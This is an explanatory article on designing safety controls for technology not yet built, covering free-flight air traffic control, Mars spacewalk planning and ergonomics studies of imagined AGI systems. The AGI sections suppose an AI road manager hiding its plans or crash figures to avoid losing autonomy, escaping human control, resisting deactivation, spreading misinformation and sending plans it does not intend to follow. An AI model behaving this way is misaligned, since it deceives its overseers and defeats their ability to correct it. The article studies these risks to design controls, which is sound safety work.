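# The envisioned-world problem: how safety engineers design controls for technology that does not yet exist

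## What the envisioned-world problem is

The envisioned-world problem is the difficulty of designing for a future system that nobody can yet observe, when building the system will change the work, the people who do it and the ways things fail. The name comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. In the late 1990s, researchers were trying to find out how air traffic control would work under rules no country had adopted. Engineers in nuclear power, spaceflight and biology have met the same difficulty whenever they had to specify safeguards before the hazard existed.

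### Free flight

American airliners in the early 1990s flew mostly along fixed airways, and controllers on the ground had to approve changes of heading or altitude. Airlines blamed this system for delays and wasted fuel, and from 1994 they pushed to replace it with "free flight". RTCA, a non-profit that advises the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), wrote the definition of free flight, which the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) reproduces. Operators would have "the freedom to select their path and speed in real-time". Controllers would impose restrictions only to keep aircraft apart, avoid overloading airports, keep traffic out of special-use airspace and preserve safety generally. FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, reported at the time that the pilot would choose the route, speed and altitude instead of the controller.

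The controller would become a manager of exceptions, leaving routine flying to the crews and stepping in when two aircraft could not sort out a conflict or when the sky got too crowded. On paper this is a lighter job. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), wanted to know whether anyone could actually do it, and ran into an awkward fact. Airspace of this kind existed "nowhere in the world". Nor could they study today's controllers and extrapolate, because free flight departed too far from present practice for conclusions about the one to hold for the other. (They ended up giving working controllers and pilots invented emergencies to resolve under the proposed rules.)

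A year later, Woods and Dekker (2000) posed the problem as a general question in *Anticipating the effects of technological change*. Human-factors researchers normally study how experts do a job now and pass the findings to designers. But new technology changes the job, what counts as expertise in it, and how it goes wrong. Findings about present practice may therefore describe ways of working that the new design will eliminate.

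Miller and Feigh (2019), in *Addressing the envisioned world problem*, draw this as a graph, with technological capability on the vertical axis and the state of the work on the horizontal. A designer who plans a simple upgrade expects to move straight up, with better tools and the same work. In Miller and Feigh's account this never happens, because the tool also changes the work, often in a way nobody chose. Sometimes the people doing the work don't adopt the tool. Air traffic controllers rejected electronic versions of the flight strips on which they track each aircraft, and astronauts made little use of electronic checklists. Hoffman (2005) had already stated the idea as an "Envisioned World Principle", which holds that even technology designed around its users will change the setting in which people work, possibly for the worse.

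### Four properties of an envisioned system

Woods and Dekker describe four properties of envisioned systems, which Miller and Feigh restate: plurality, underspecification, a lack of grounding in evidence, and overconfidence among advocates. Free flight had all four, to different degrees.

Plurality means that several versions of the future are in circulation at once. The National Research Council panel observed that different players had "very different notions" of free flight, including how free it would be and where it would apply. In one version, crews manoeuvred as they wished while controllers watched passively until danger developed. In a more cautious one, pilots announced each manoeuvre and carried it out unless a controller vetoed it. In the most conservative, pilots asked and controllers approved, much as in the existing system but far more often. Whether free flight was safe therefore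 depended on which version was meant. By September 1998, the FAA was planning a phased introduction in which controllers kept the final say, according to *National Airspace System* (1998), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

Underspecification means that each version leaves things out. Pilots who separate themselves from one another need right-of-way rules, and the rules at the time required little beyond keeping other traffic in sight, yielding to the aircraft on the right and turning right to avoid a conflict. Nobody had settled whether a small, agile aircraft should do more of the maneuvering than a heavy one, or when a pilot should turn, climb or slow down. Some planners expected crews to negotiate the answers with each other as they converged.

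An envisioned concept can also be disconnected from the relevant research, or contradict it. Advocates of free flight expected controllers to have less to do, but Dekker and Woods point out that, in studies of earlier automation, moving a person up to a supervising role tended to change the demands of the job without reducing them. In a 1997 simulation, which the National Research Council panel reviewed, Endsley and colleagues tested different levels of pilot authority. When pilots had the most authority, aircraft more often came closer together than the rules allowed, and controllers understood the traffic less well. The panel accepted that free flight might reduce the routine work of deciding and communicating while increasing the work of monitoring, but the advocates' unqualified claim of a lighter workload went well beyond what anyone had measured.

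Woods and Dekker describe the last property, overconfidence, as advocates' belief that if the system works, the predicted consequences will follow, and *only* those. The National Route Program, an existing scheme that was a partial step toward free flight, had other consequences too. It let airlines choose and file more direct routes, which brought the predicted savings. The GAO reported that the FAA put these at over $40 million a year for the industry. But several aircraft would request the same favourable route, bunch up on it and slow each other down, and controllers sent some of them back to the ordinary route after they had already lost considerable time.

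Overconfidence is the hardest of the four to establish. A reader can verify plurality and underspecification by comparing the planning documents, but overconfidence is a claim about what people believed, and many people involved in free flight were wary. The FAA published a list of 46 critical issues. The National Research Council panel went further and advised against giving pilots broad authority, preferring more direct routes with responsibility for separation kept on the ground.

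### What operating experience normally supplies

Safety engineers use a few everyday words in narrow senses. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under unfavourable conditions. Two airliners a mile apart at the same altitude are in a hazardous state even though both usually land safely. A *control* is anything that keeps the system out of such a state. It may be a cockpit collision-avoidance unit, a separation rule, a controller's task of watching the radar, or a regulator's duty to approve equipment before airlines fly with it. A *safety constraint* is a requirement that the system must never do something, or must always maintain something, set before anyone has chosen the means. For example, "Aircraft must never come closer than the minimum separation" applies equally to fixed airways and to free flight, which is a large part of its appeal to people designing for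 the future.

The envisioned-world problem concerns a *sociotechnical system*, meaning a technology together with the people, organisations and rules that build, run and oversee it. The National Research Council panel divided the airspace into controllers, airline dispatchers and managers, pilots with their aircraft, and the automation on the ground. Controllers are responsible for the safety of everyone in the air, an airline cares more about the efficiency of its own fleet, and a pilot is concerned mainly with one aircraft. Because these goals differ, a control that depends on cooperation between them can fail even when every machine works correctly.

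Engineers rely heavily on experience of operating a system to decide which controls it needs and whether they are good enough. Accident and near-miss records show which hazards lead to losses, and how. Commercial aviation became as safe as it is partly because investigators studied a long series of crashes and close calls, and regulators turned the lessons into rules. Engineers calculate component failure rates by counting failures during use, such as the number of transponder failures in a given number of flying hours. An analyst can combine these rates in a fault tree, a diagram that works backward from an accident to the combinations of failures that would produce it. Engineers also watch people at work to learn about shortcuts and informal fixes that aren't in any manual.

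Some of this still applies to an envisioned system. A satellite receiver fails about as often under new rules as under old ones, and the closing speed of two jets can still be calculated. But the analyst has no data on the new work. In free flight, that meant not knowing how often two crews would misunderstand each other while negotiating a manoeuvre, or how late a controller who had been watching passively would notice trouble. One risk model then under development for NASA, designed to judge the safety of flying aircraft closer together, combined fault trees with pilots' and controllers' response times but contained no detailed model of human factors. The panel thought models that included the human operator were necessary for predicting whether free flight would be safe. A clean accident record doesn't help either if the system has never run.

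The gap also skews analysts' attention. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire (2025) argues that standard risk-analysis methods focus analysts on what they know and can support with evidence, and away from novel and extreme possibilities. An analyst with thousands of hours of transponder data and no data on how crews negotiate is likely to analyze the transponders more carefully than the negotiation.

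### Early evidence, late influence

Dekker and Woods decided against waiting for a realistic simulator, because experience across almost every field of human-machine interaction had shown that designs become harder to change as time passes. They took the argument for waiting seriously, since a year or two might bring specifications, then hardware, then a simulator that would give more valuable results than a sketch. An earlier report from the same project, by Smith, McCoy and colleagues (1996), in *Human-Centered Technologies and Procedures for Future Air Traffic Management*, charted the available research methods and showed that the richest tests cost the most and became available late in development.

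Waiting can be very expensive. Miller and Feigh cite an automated air traffic control system that took 14 years and $5 billion and never went into service. They blame its developers for concentrating on the technology without working out what the future job would be, though a failure on that scale probably had more than one cause. The wait can also continue after a system enters service. The National Research Council panel warned that it might not be possible to assess free flight's safety benefits accurately until several years after its introduction. By then, airlines would have bought the equipment and controllers would have learned the new job.

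David Collingridge had described the same problem on a larger scale in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it is now usually called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, a society could still change its course cheaply, but nobody can foresee the harm well enough to justify doing so. By the time the harm is plain, the technology is so much a part of the economy and daily life that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gives the example of a British royal commission in the early twentieth century, which judged that the most serious problem with motor cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. People could see the dust and act on it, but nobody could then have made a convincing case for restricting cars because of what they would later do to cities.

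The two versions differ in what makes a technology hard to change. Dekker and Woods point to the development programme, where specifications become fixed and money is spent before the system has any users, while Collingridge points to how the wider world adapts to the technology after release. Their remedies differ too. Dekker and Woods tried to get better evidence early. Collingridge doubted that forecasting could ever improve enough, so he favoured technologies and decisions that people can still correct once they find out they were wrong. A designer can do both, but they compete for time and money, and making a system easy to correct later may make it less efficient from the start.

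### Three kinds of ignorance

"We don't know how it will behave" can mean at least three things about a future system, and they call for different work.

The design may still be undecided. Free-flight planners wanted an alert zone around each aircraft, with a boundary at which the pilot would get advice to manoeuvre. In 1998 they had not yet defined the zone exactly, and many thought it should be based on time to contact rather than distance. Experiments cannot reveal where the boundary lies, because it is a design choice. Either someone has to make that choice, or the safety analyst has to write requirements that hold for any choice.

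Even when every rule of a design is written down, its behaviour may be hard to predict. In simulations of direct routing, aircraft saved time in the cruise, as expected, but could then lose much of it at the edge of the airspace around a busy airport, where early arrivals had to queue for a controller to handle them one by one. The software in the cockpit collision-avoidance system had fixed rules for a fairly simple problem, two aircraft that could only climb or descend, yet those rules proved far from perfect in service. Analysis, simulation and testing can all reduce this kind of uncertainty, provided the design stays unchanged for long enough to study it.

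People around a system also adapt to it, in ways that can surprise designers who understand their equipment completely. Smith and colleagues describe an example from the expansion of the National Route Program. One airline began filing its flights from southern Florida to Minneapolis along a new route that crossed the departure lanes of Chicago O'Hare. The airline had broken no rule and no component had failed, but controllers found the crossing traffic too complex to handle. They refused the route or steered the flights around the area, which added significant time and fuel use. A similar problem arose with east-west traffic over Chicago. The control centre created new high-altitude sectors to let those flights through as filed, then had to restrict the airport's own arrivals and departures because there was not enough capacity. Each party was responding sensibly to the previous one's move.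 Bench tests of the equipment would not have revealed these problems, because they arose from airlines' need to keep schedules and the limit on how much traffic controllers could track.

Ergonomics researchers brought the question to AI. Since 2022 they have treated artificial general intelligence (AGI), an imagined AI able to do the full range of human intellectual tasks, as an envisioned world, and have modelled AGI systems that nobody has built. AI also changes the balance among the three kinds of ignorance. Developers train a large model rather than write out its behaviour rule by rule, so they can have the finished model, know exactly how they made it, and still be unsure what it will do.

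## Modelling the future system and removing its parts

*Work domain analysis* lets an analyst describe a future system before anyone knows what tasks people will perform in it. It covers the system's purposes, values, functions and objects, and the limits the system will have to work within, but leaves out the tasks people perform today. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen developed the chart at its centre, and Kim Vicente's textbook *Cognitive Work Analysis* (1999) made the method part of a larger set for designing tools around people's work. Researchers have since used it to plan equipment for astronauts on Mars. They have also used it to look for risks in imagined AGI systems, by removing parts of the model and asking what would go wrong.

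### The abstraction hierarchy

The analyst first draws a boundary around the system, then fills in a chart called an *abstraction hierarchy*, which usually has five levels. For a spacewalk, the entries might look like this:

| Level | What the analyst enters | Spacewalk example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purposes | Why the system exists | Finish the work outside and bring the crew back alive |
| Abstract functions, or values and priorities | The principles and measures for judging whether the system is meeting its purposes | Oxygen in reserve, time remaining |
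| Generalised functions | Work that has to get done, whoever or whatever does it | Keep to the timeline, manage life support |
| Physical functions | What each piece of equipment can do | Supply oxygen, carry voices |
| Physical objects | The equipment itself | Suit, tank, radio, paper checklist |

Lines connect each entry to entries on the levels directly above and below. The entries above show why it is needed, and those below show how it is achieved. For example, the tank supplies oxygen as part of managing life support, which maintains a reserve so that the crew can get home. In a future system, the bottom of the chart is mostly guesswork, but the gaps there are useful because a function with nothing beneath it is a necessary job that no existing equipment or person can yet do.

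The chart omits tasks because they depend heavily on tools. An astronaut with a paper checklist turns pages and ticks boxes, while one with a tablet might acknowledge alerts, but keeping to the timeline is the same function in both cases. Miller and Feigh hold that the top three levels stay the same whatever the underlying technology, and that most of the constraints on existing work will also apply in the future. Some physical constraints are firmer, since no future equipment will make a radio signal travel faster than light.

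Purposes are less certain to carry over to the future system, as Miller and Feigh's case shows. Spacewalks had not included scientific exploration since the Apollo programme, but a crew on Mars would go outside largely to do science. A model based only on the International Space Station would have left out this purpose, so the researchers went back to the Apollo records. The purposes at the top of the hierarchy mostly still hold when only the tools change, but the analyst has to check each one again if the mission changes too.

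### Planning spacewalks on Mars

Miller and Feigh call the usual way to reach an envisioned system the technology-driven path. It begins with a tool that is expected to solve a problem in today's work. The developers install it, users find ways around its defects or reject it, and the developers try again until they reach the result they wanted or the money runs out. On the work-driven path, designers hold the tools constant and change the setting first. They ask, for example, where today's checklists, displays and procedures would fail if a crew took them to Mars, and they propose new technology only after answering that question.

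The communication delay sets Mars apart. Miller and Feigh put the one-way signal time between Earth and Mars at 4 to 20 minutes, and the developer who wrote their software gives a range of 4 to 22 in *Hurtling through Space* (2018). With a 22-minute delay, a question and its answer take 44 minutes. Spacewalkers today rely on specialists on the ground who can reply at once. Of all spacewalks up to July 2016, 28% had a significant incident that required those specialists to intervene immediately. Designers therefore know, long before anyone has chosen a Mars spacecraft, that the crew will have to take over much of mission control's job. Scientia (2018), a science-communication publication, describes the difficulty as moving the work of many people on the ground to a single operator in deep space, the crew member who stays inside and supports the astronauts outside.

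About two of the project's four years went into modelling present-day spacewalks. Miller and Feigh interviewed flight controllers and managers and studied video and audio from the space station, the Shuttle and Apollo. They first drew a diagram of who passed what information to whom. People in the field knew the suits and tools well, but the diagram showed that even experts did not always realise how much the ground staff did during a spacewalk. The researchers then built two abstraction hierarchies, one for the people running the spacewalk and one for the environment around them. They also charted the functions against the phases of a spacewalk and concentrated on the two functions that were active throughout, managing the timeline and managing life support.

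Miller and Feigh used a *decision ladder* to work out what a software designer should put on a screen, since a hierarchy does not specify this. The ladder is a diagram of the states of knowledge a person passes through on the way to a decision. They wrote each state as a question that a flight controller needed to answer, and ignored how controllers currently found the answer, because that depended on their present tools. Each question became at least one pair of requirements. For the question of whether the crew is behind schedule, for instance, one requirement would be to support that judgement and the other to show the elapsed time next to the planned time. Flight controllers reviewed the models over a series of interviews.

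Miller and Feigh then took part in three NASA programmes that simulate missions on Earth, to see what the planned work might look like and what others were already developing. Finally, they built a smaller laboratory simulation with a researcher, two stand-in astronauts and a participant who played the operator inside. They designed two workstations that supported the same functions, one with static paper tools modelled on current practice and the other with new software that brought the scattered information together. To make the simulated crews run early or late by realistic amounts, they measured how far Apollo moonwalks had varied from plan. The participants were novices and spent as long in training as in testing.

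Their article is mainly about the method and doesn't report how the participants performed on the two workstations, which Miller addressed in his doctoral thesis. It does show that a team can use records of present work to build a testable tool for work that nobody yet does, and can trace each feature of the tool back to a requirement. It was still unclear whether the requirements met two of the standards engineers expect, that a requirement is feasible and that someone can verify whether a design meets it. NASA researchers later adopted the software, which suggests that they found it useful but is little evidence of how it would work on Mars.

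Miller and Feigh acknowledge that this was one example in one field, that they explored only a small part of the possible designs, and that the simulations relied on many assumptions. They also didn't feed the laboratory results back into the larger simulations. Nobody ran the same project along the technology-driven path for comparison, so the case for the work-driven path rests more on argument and past failures of the alternative than on this trial. One later project supports their view that requirements stay valid longer than tools do. UC Davis' *AI-Enabled Decision Support for EVA Operations* describes AI systems meant to reproduce mission control's abilities inside a spacecraft or spacesuit. The technology is new, but the project starts from the same signal delay and lack of help from Earth.

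### Broken nodes and broken links

In the *broken nodes* method, the analyst takes an entry in the abstraction hierarchy, a chart of everything the system needs, supposes that the entry is absent or works badly, and follows its links to see what else is affected. Removing a physical object, such as a radio, gives results much like those of an ordinary failure analysis. Removing something higher up can reveal more. Suppose that an armed aircraft has the purpose of destroying a target, and that one of its values is to avoid harming civilians. If the analyst removes that value, the sensors, engines and weapons still work perfectly and the aircraft still destroys its target, so a search for broken components would find nothing wrong.

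*Broken links* looks at communication and builds on Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST), a framework that the ergonomist Neville Stanton and others have applied to air traffic control, submarine control rooms and military command. An EAST analyst draws three networks: the tasks and how they depend on one another, the agents (people, organisations and machines) and who communicates with whom, and the pieces of information in use. Combining the networks shows which information must pass between each pair of tasks and each pair of agents. In 2017 Stanton and Harvey added the risk method, in which the analyst cuts each connection in turn and records what could happen if the information does not get through.

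*Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (McLean, King and colleagues, 2023) applies this procedure to MILTON, an imagined AGI that runs a road network under the supervision of a team of human controllers. MILTON should send the controllers its plans. When the analyst removes that link, the controllers can no longer compare what MILTON intends to do with what it is supposed to do, and may lose the ability to keep it under appropriate control. McLean and colleagues classify this risk as "MILTON removing itself from human control".

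They propose a control that displays the AGI's *situation awareness*, its grasp of what is going on, and gives access to its data, simulations and plans. An engineer could express the aim as a safety constraint that MILTON must never carry out a plan its controllers have had no chance to inspect. One way to meet this constraint would be to hold each plan until the controllers confirm they have received it.

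A cut in the diagram can represent a failed cable or MILTON hiding its plans. McLean and colleagues allow for both, and suggest that MILTON could conceal rising crash figures to avoid losing some of its autonomy. A second cable would guard against cable failure but not concealment, which calls for a source of information that MILTON doesn't control. The method also concentrates on missing information, so an analyst would have to add false information as a separate kind of failure. If MILTON sent a plan it didn't intend to follow, the link would be intact and the confirmation step would work as designed.

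### An AGI in charge of the roads

McLean and colleagues set MILTON, the Multi-functional Intelligent Learning Traffic Optimisation Network, around 2050, a date they chose to fit surveys of when AGI might arrive. It is the first version of a government-owned system that manages the roads of one Australian state. It directs autonomous vehicles, signs, surveillance and other equipment, but people still drive some of the cars on those roads. Its goals are to make the roads safer, more efficient, and environmentally and economically sustainable.

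The authors invented this world themselves in three online workshops. In the first, they discussed which current road transport functions an AGI could take over. In the other two, they built MILTON's abstraction hierarchy. They drew on research literature and on an existing model of the *control structure* of Australian road transport, a diagram of who or what directs each part of the system and what information comes back. Six of them then worked together for two days to turn this material into EAST networks, which the other authors reviewed. One analyst cut the links, a second checked the results, and the whole group settled disagreements by discussion.

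The networks contained five main tasks divided into 37 sub-tasks, 33 agents and 41 pieces of information. The agents included cyclists, police, insurers, social media and roadside cameras. Only one of the five main tasks, managing the AGI system itself, was under human monitoring. Cutting links between tasks produced 141 risks, and cutting links between agents produced another 222, for a total of 363. The authors sorted them by the harm they could do, and one risk could fall into several categories:

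| What the risk affects | From links between tasks | From links between agents | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Safety | 65 | 118 | 183 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 | 132 |
| Public relations | 38 | 35 | 73 |
| Design | none listed | 26 | 26 |
| Environment | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Human control of MILTON | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Economic performance | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Compliance | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Self-preservation by MILTON | 1 | 2 | 3 |

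Most of these risks exist in any large traffic system. For example, manufacturers can't use crash data to build safer cars if it doesn't reach them, and drivers plan unsafe trips when they don't learn about road conditions. These risks do not depend on MILTON being especially intelligent, and a present-day traffic authority could use many of them as a checklist.

The public-relations category is more original, as McLean and colleagues found no earlier research that had identified managing the public's view of MILTON as a source of AGI risk. This task was connected to every other task in the model. If MILTON gives people too little information about its performance, they may distrust it, and the government may have to switch it off. The finding follows from giving the AGI a specific job, because a discussion of AGI in general would not include commuters who could lose trust in it.

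The model also shows how MILTON might depend on things its designers had not intended. It could not do its work without widespread monitoring of road users, which the public might not accept. With 37 competing sub-tasks, it might drop some or combine others in ways that its human colleagues could not follow. McLean and colleagues suggest setting minimum and maximum priorities for tasks, or programming explicit rules for trading one goal against another. Since MILTON would probably have no direct connection to cyclists, motorcyclists or pedestrians, it would have to influence them through apps and the media. The researchers worry that it might spread misinformation, or campaign to get fallible human drivers off the road altogether.

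The last of these worries goes well beyond what cutting links can show. The network shows that apps and social media would be important channels, but the idea that MILTON would use them to manipulate people comes from elsewhere, in particular from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis*. It holds that sufficiently intelligent agents will develop similar sub-goals, such as acquiring resources and preventing anyone from deactivating them, whatever their main goals are. The paper had already listed an AGI's escape from human control among the risks raised by earlier writers, so its presence in the model is unsurprising. The paper added detail about which missing information could allow such an escape: MILTON's objectives, plans, behaviour, reasons, awareness and imagined scenarios.

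### The combat aircraft and three families of controls

The same research group, based at the University of the Sunshine Coast in Australia, began with a broader study. In *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems*, Salmon, Carden and Hancock (2021) considered how 15 categories of ergonomics method might help to design Prometheus, an imagined AGI from a book by the physicist Max Tegmark. They concluded that every category could contribute, though some methods would need extending. The studies of MILTON and of an uncrewed combat aircraft then applied particular methods.

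In *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it*, Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2022) applied broken nodes to the aircraft, which an AGI would operate. They found that the most critical risks arose when the AGI pursued its goals at the expense of the system's other values, or became too intelligent for people to manage, rather than when it performed badly. A conventional safety programme looks for parts that fail to do their job, so it is poorly suited to finding either risk.

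Two years later the group added broken links. *When tomorrow comes* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2024) sorts the aircraft's risks into five categories. *Sub-optimal performance* covers the AGI doing its job poorly, and the group thinks existing defence design processes can manage most of these risks. *Goal alignment* concerns an AGI whose goals conflict with what people want from it, and *super-intelligence* one that has outgrown human management. They say conventional safety management has never encountered either of these two. The remaining categories are *over-control*, meaning control carried too far, and *enfeeblement*, AI researchers' term for people losing skills and independence as machines take over their work.

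Separating the risks this way shows where existing practice is enough. A defence ministry already knows how to test whether a sensor meets its specification, but it has no equivalent test for whether an aircraft will keep to the values behind its orders when breaking them would make the mission easier. The claim that two categories are new is strongest if it refers to a machine as the source of the danger, because organisations have often pursued one goal at the expense of another and safety engineers have plenty of experience with that.

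For the risks that existing processes can't handle, the group proposes three families of controls. UniSC's *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence*, the university's page for the project, describes them:

- Controls on developers are meant to ensure that the people designing an AGI create a safe one. A rule about the quality of training data would belong here. McLean and colleagues say that MILTON's developers would need complete and varied data, because missing information would undermine its reasoning.
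- Controls inside the AGI include common sense, morals, operating procedures and rules for making decisions. MILTON's rules for trading one goal against another are an example.
- Controls in the wider system include regulation, codes of practice, monitoring, maintenance and infrastructure. The team that supervises MILTON belongs in this family, as would an independent source of crash data.

The families help engineers spot a plan that relies too heavily on one kind of control. If every safeguard against MILTON hiding its plans depends on MILTON's own honesty, they all sit inside the AGI and can fail together. But the families only categorise controls, and someone still has to design them. The university's project set out to design and test controls of each kind over three years. The road and aircraft studies call for more work on controls, and it is not easy to find a later study from 2025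 or 2026 in which the group tested them.

### Who checks the model

In the spacewalk project, people who did the existing job reviewed the models. In the road study, the same authors invented MILTON, decided what it needed to know, cut the connections and judged the consequences. If they forgot an agent or misunderstood how a traffic control room works, the mistake would pass unchecked from the model into the list of risks. Agreement among the authors shows only that they shared a view of this world, and another team might have built a different one.

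McLean and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the team validated the networks or the risks. In their defence, they say that several of them had developed the EAST methods, that the team had long experience in road safety, and that there were no experts to ask because, to their knowledge, nobody was building an AGI to manage roads. This is fair for the system as a whole, but many people know parts of it. A traffic controller could have said which information matters in the first minute after a crash, and an engineer of autonomous vehicles could have checked what the cars would report. Two teams could also have worked separately from the same description of MILTON and compared their lists, which would at least have measured how much the results depended on the analysts.

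The authors also acknowledge that they did not examine MILTON's connection to the internet, the risk of cyberattack, or interactions between agents that did not involve MILTON, such as those between drivers and the government. They describe their results as only a subset of the possible risks, and that subset may be quite small. The published network has 546 connections between agents, and about 31 of them involve MILTON, according to its figures. If the analysts cut only those, they left more than nine-tenths of the network intact. When the National Route Program let American airlines choose more of their own routes in the 1990s, some of the surprises came from airlines and controllers reacting to one another. The road study excluded comparable interactions, such as those between drivers and police.

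Other researchers have tried to widen the model's boundary. *Development of Rasmussen’s risk management framework for analysing multi-level sociotechnical influences* (2022) introduces a tool for considering the social forces around an envisioned work system as well as the interactions between people and machines within it. Analysts using a wider model leave out less, but they have to invent more of the system.

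The total of 363 does not measure how dangerous MILTON would be, either. It depends partly on how finely the authors divided up the information. If they had combined "road conditions" and "hazards" into one item, the total would have fallen without the roads being any safer. The authors counted how often each category occurred and did not estimate how likely or severe each risk was. Efficiency accounts for 132 risks and human control of MILTON for 21, but these counts do not show that traffic jams deserve six times as much attention as losing control of the whole system.

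The authors judged that all 141 risks from the task links, and 221 of the 222 from the agent links, could hinder learning or improvement in MILTON, the road system, or both, so this category barely separates the risks. They present the effect on MILTON's learning as a core finding, but it follows almost automatically from a method that withholds information. They concede that the harm from missing data may seem obvious, but answer that earlier AI risk research had seldom considered what an AGI would need to know in a particular job. That is a good reason to list the information, but a designer deciding which safeguards to build first would still need a ranking by severity, or some way of finding the few links whose loss could cause a disaster.

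MILTON does not exist yet, so its behaviour cannot confirm or refute the list. Even so, cutting every link in turn has a practical advantage over asking a group of experts what worries them. It makes the analysts consider dull connections as well as frightening ones, and it leaves a record that critics can dispute line by line, for example by pointing to a missing agent or an implausible consequence. A general warning that AGI may be dangerous is much harder to dispute in this way.

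A deeper difficulty is that work domain analysis copes with new technology by assuming that the purposes at the top of its hierarchy stay the same while tools and tasks change. This is reasonable for a spacewalk, because a spacesuit cannot change the mission's purpose. But McLean and colleagues expect MILTON to keep learning, and they consider the possibility that it will change its own goals. If it does, the level that the method treats as most stable could change, and an analyst working from the 2050 model would be checking links in a system that no longer had the same purpose.

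## Rehearsing future incidents with real practitioners

In the 1990s, researchers studying free flight brought in the people whose jobs it would change. They invented emergencies for the planned system, taught working controllers and pilots its rules, and watched them try to cope. This *future-incident method* needs no working equipment, so researchers can use it years before a simulator is ready. McLean and colleagues did not involve traffic controllers when they worked out what the supervisors of an AGI that runs the roads would need to know.

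### How a rehearsal works

The researchers begin with the planned rules, which for free flight came from RTCA's 1995 proposal. They then invent a failure or near miss that could happen if the system worked as its planners expected. The trigger should be possible with any generation of technology, so that the incident doesn't depend on guesses about equipment nobody has designed. Radios can fail and cabins can lose pressure no matter who is responsible for keeping aircraft apart. Dekker and Woods used both triggers, along with thunderstorms, clear-air turbulence and a request for priority to refuel in mid-air. Controllers, pilots, dispatchers and airline safety officers from several countries helped them look for the system's weak points, and none of these people took part in the later sessions.

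Their experiments were part of a larger NASA-funded project, in which Smith and colleagues tried three versions of the method with 40 practitioners. In one, an interviewer took experts through a scenario and asked how likely the events were and how they would prevent or recover from them. In another, participants read a formal investigation report on an incident that had supposedly happened, and discussed how the system could have avoided it. The most elaborate version was a role-play on a gaming board that showed aircraft and sectors of airspace. Smith and colleagues asked participants what the equipment would have to do for them to succeed, without simulating particular screens or software. A session could therefore produce design requirements as well as a list of problems.

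### One silent aircraft

For the role-play they describe in detail, Dekker and Woods invited four working controllers with an average of almost 14 years' experience, a flight dispatcher with 10 years and a pilot with 32. The participants came to the laboratory over several days. They learned the new procedures from fake pages of future controllers' handbooks and official circulars, which is how they would normally learn about a rule change. Then they gathered around a static picture of a future radar screen, and the researchers briefed them much as a controller going off duty briefs the next one.

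The picture showed two crossing streams of air traffic. One aircraft had just reported that it was starting a climb when its radio and altitude-reporting equipment failed, so nobody knew its height. It then began transmitting 7600, the code for a communications failure. It was bound for its home base, where the airline had maintenance facilities, but the crew might instead land at the nearest suitable airport.

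From this point the participants decided how the story developed. They marked possible movements on the radar picture, argued over proposals and looked up the rules. Dekker and Woods set no strict time limit because they wanted the group to explore as many developments as possible. They videotaped and transcribed the sessions, then used individual remarks and actions to build a general account of the decisions involved.

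The group first tried to work out where the aircraft was and what it would do. Its last reported altitude was 33,000 feet, but it could have reached 37,000. One controller expected it to head for the nearest suitable airport, while another thought it would fly to its approach point and circle until its scheduled arrival time. The pilot doubted that most crews would carry on to their home base. A procedure for radio failure already existed, but Dekker and Woods point out that a crew will not necessarily do what a procedure describes. Someone suggested calling the airline's dispatchers, who might be receiving engine data that would show whether the aircraft was climbing. Another participant objected to the amount of coordination this would take. Dekker and Woods saw a wider danger that, in a future incident, all the information needed to solve the problem might exist somewhere in the system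 without anyone being able to assemble it in time.

The participants then considered how to protect the other traffic. One controller wanted to take direct control of all incoming aircraft immediately and space them five miles apart. The others protested that suddenly taking charge of so many aircraft would be "a mad scramble", and that five miles might be twice the spacing they needed. Asking every pilot to announce each manoeuvre in advance would overload the controller with messages during an emergency. They considered controlling only the aircraft at the front of the stream, but then they wouldn't know what those behind would do, and might steer aircraft into one another. A general warning would be of little use because they couldn't say where the silent aircraft was going. Eventually one controller asked, "do we have to do anything?" Another suggested that the incoming crews would have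 a better view of the silent aircraft on their own collision-avoidance displays.

The people responsible for handling exceptional situations had persuaded themselves not to handle this one. Their reasoning was weak because the failure might also have affected the silent aircraft's collision-avoidance equipment, and the displays in other cockpits might not have shown its altitude.

### The double bind

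Dekker and Woods identified three linked decisions in the discussion: when to intervene, how many aircraft to include, and how much authority to take away from their crews. The group reached no consensus on any of them.

A controller who steps in early can't yet tell which aircraft the problem will affect, so must restrict many of them. This adds a surge of work for the controller, slows traffic across a wide area and meets resistance from pilots who see no reason for the restrictions. A controller who waits will find out which aircraft are in danger, but may then have time to give detailed instructions to only a few. The rest will still be flying as they choose in the same airspace, and the participants thought this mixture undesirable. Dekker and Woods call this a *double bind*. Their sessions on turbulence, thunderstorms and loss of cabin pressure confirmed that the three decisions depend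 on one another. People who supervise AI agents may face a version of the same double bind.

Supervisors at the Hoogovens steelworks in the Netherlands had faced a similar problem in the 1970s, according to a 1976 report that Dekker and Woods cite. They could see little of what their new automatic controls were doing. When a fault occurred, they couldn't tell how their own actions would interfere with the system's corrections, so they often let the fault get worse.

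Controllers would presumably improve with practice, but Dekker and Woods expect this to help only slightly. They suggest that controllers might even learn the wrong lesson from experience. After a late intervention that felt too close, controllers would start stepping in sooner. But once they have stepped in, they can't find out whether the aircraft would have come into conflict without them. With no sign that their caution was necessary, they may go back to intervening late, until the next scare. Dekker and Woods based this prediction partly on conversations with practitioners, and the experiment was too short to show whether the cycle occurs.

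The rules on blame could also push controllers toward early intervention. One controller told Smith and colleagues that if the FAA charged controllers with an error whenever two free-flying aircraft came too close, controllers would have to take over early in a conflict and couldn't trust the crews to resolve it. Controllers would then go on directing traffic much as before, even though the rules allowed free flight. In *Human-centred automation for ATM*, Dekker recalls a related objection from Charles Billings, another researcher on the project, who argued that nobody can hold controllers responsible for something over which they lack full authority.

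### What an alarm can measure

Planners hoped that software would tell controllers when to step in, such as when it predicted that two aircraft would pass too close or that a sector would become too crowded. Dekker and Woods object that this confuses anomalies with exceptions. An *anomaly* is an event in the traffic that departs from what is normal or expected, while an *exception* is a judgement that the people responsible for dealing with it are handling it badly, or soon will be.

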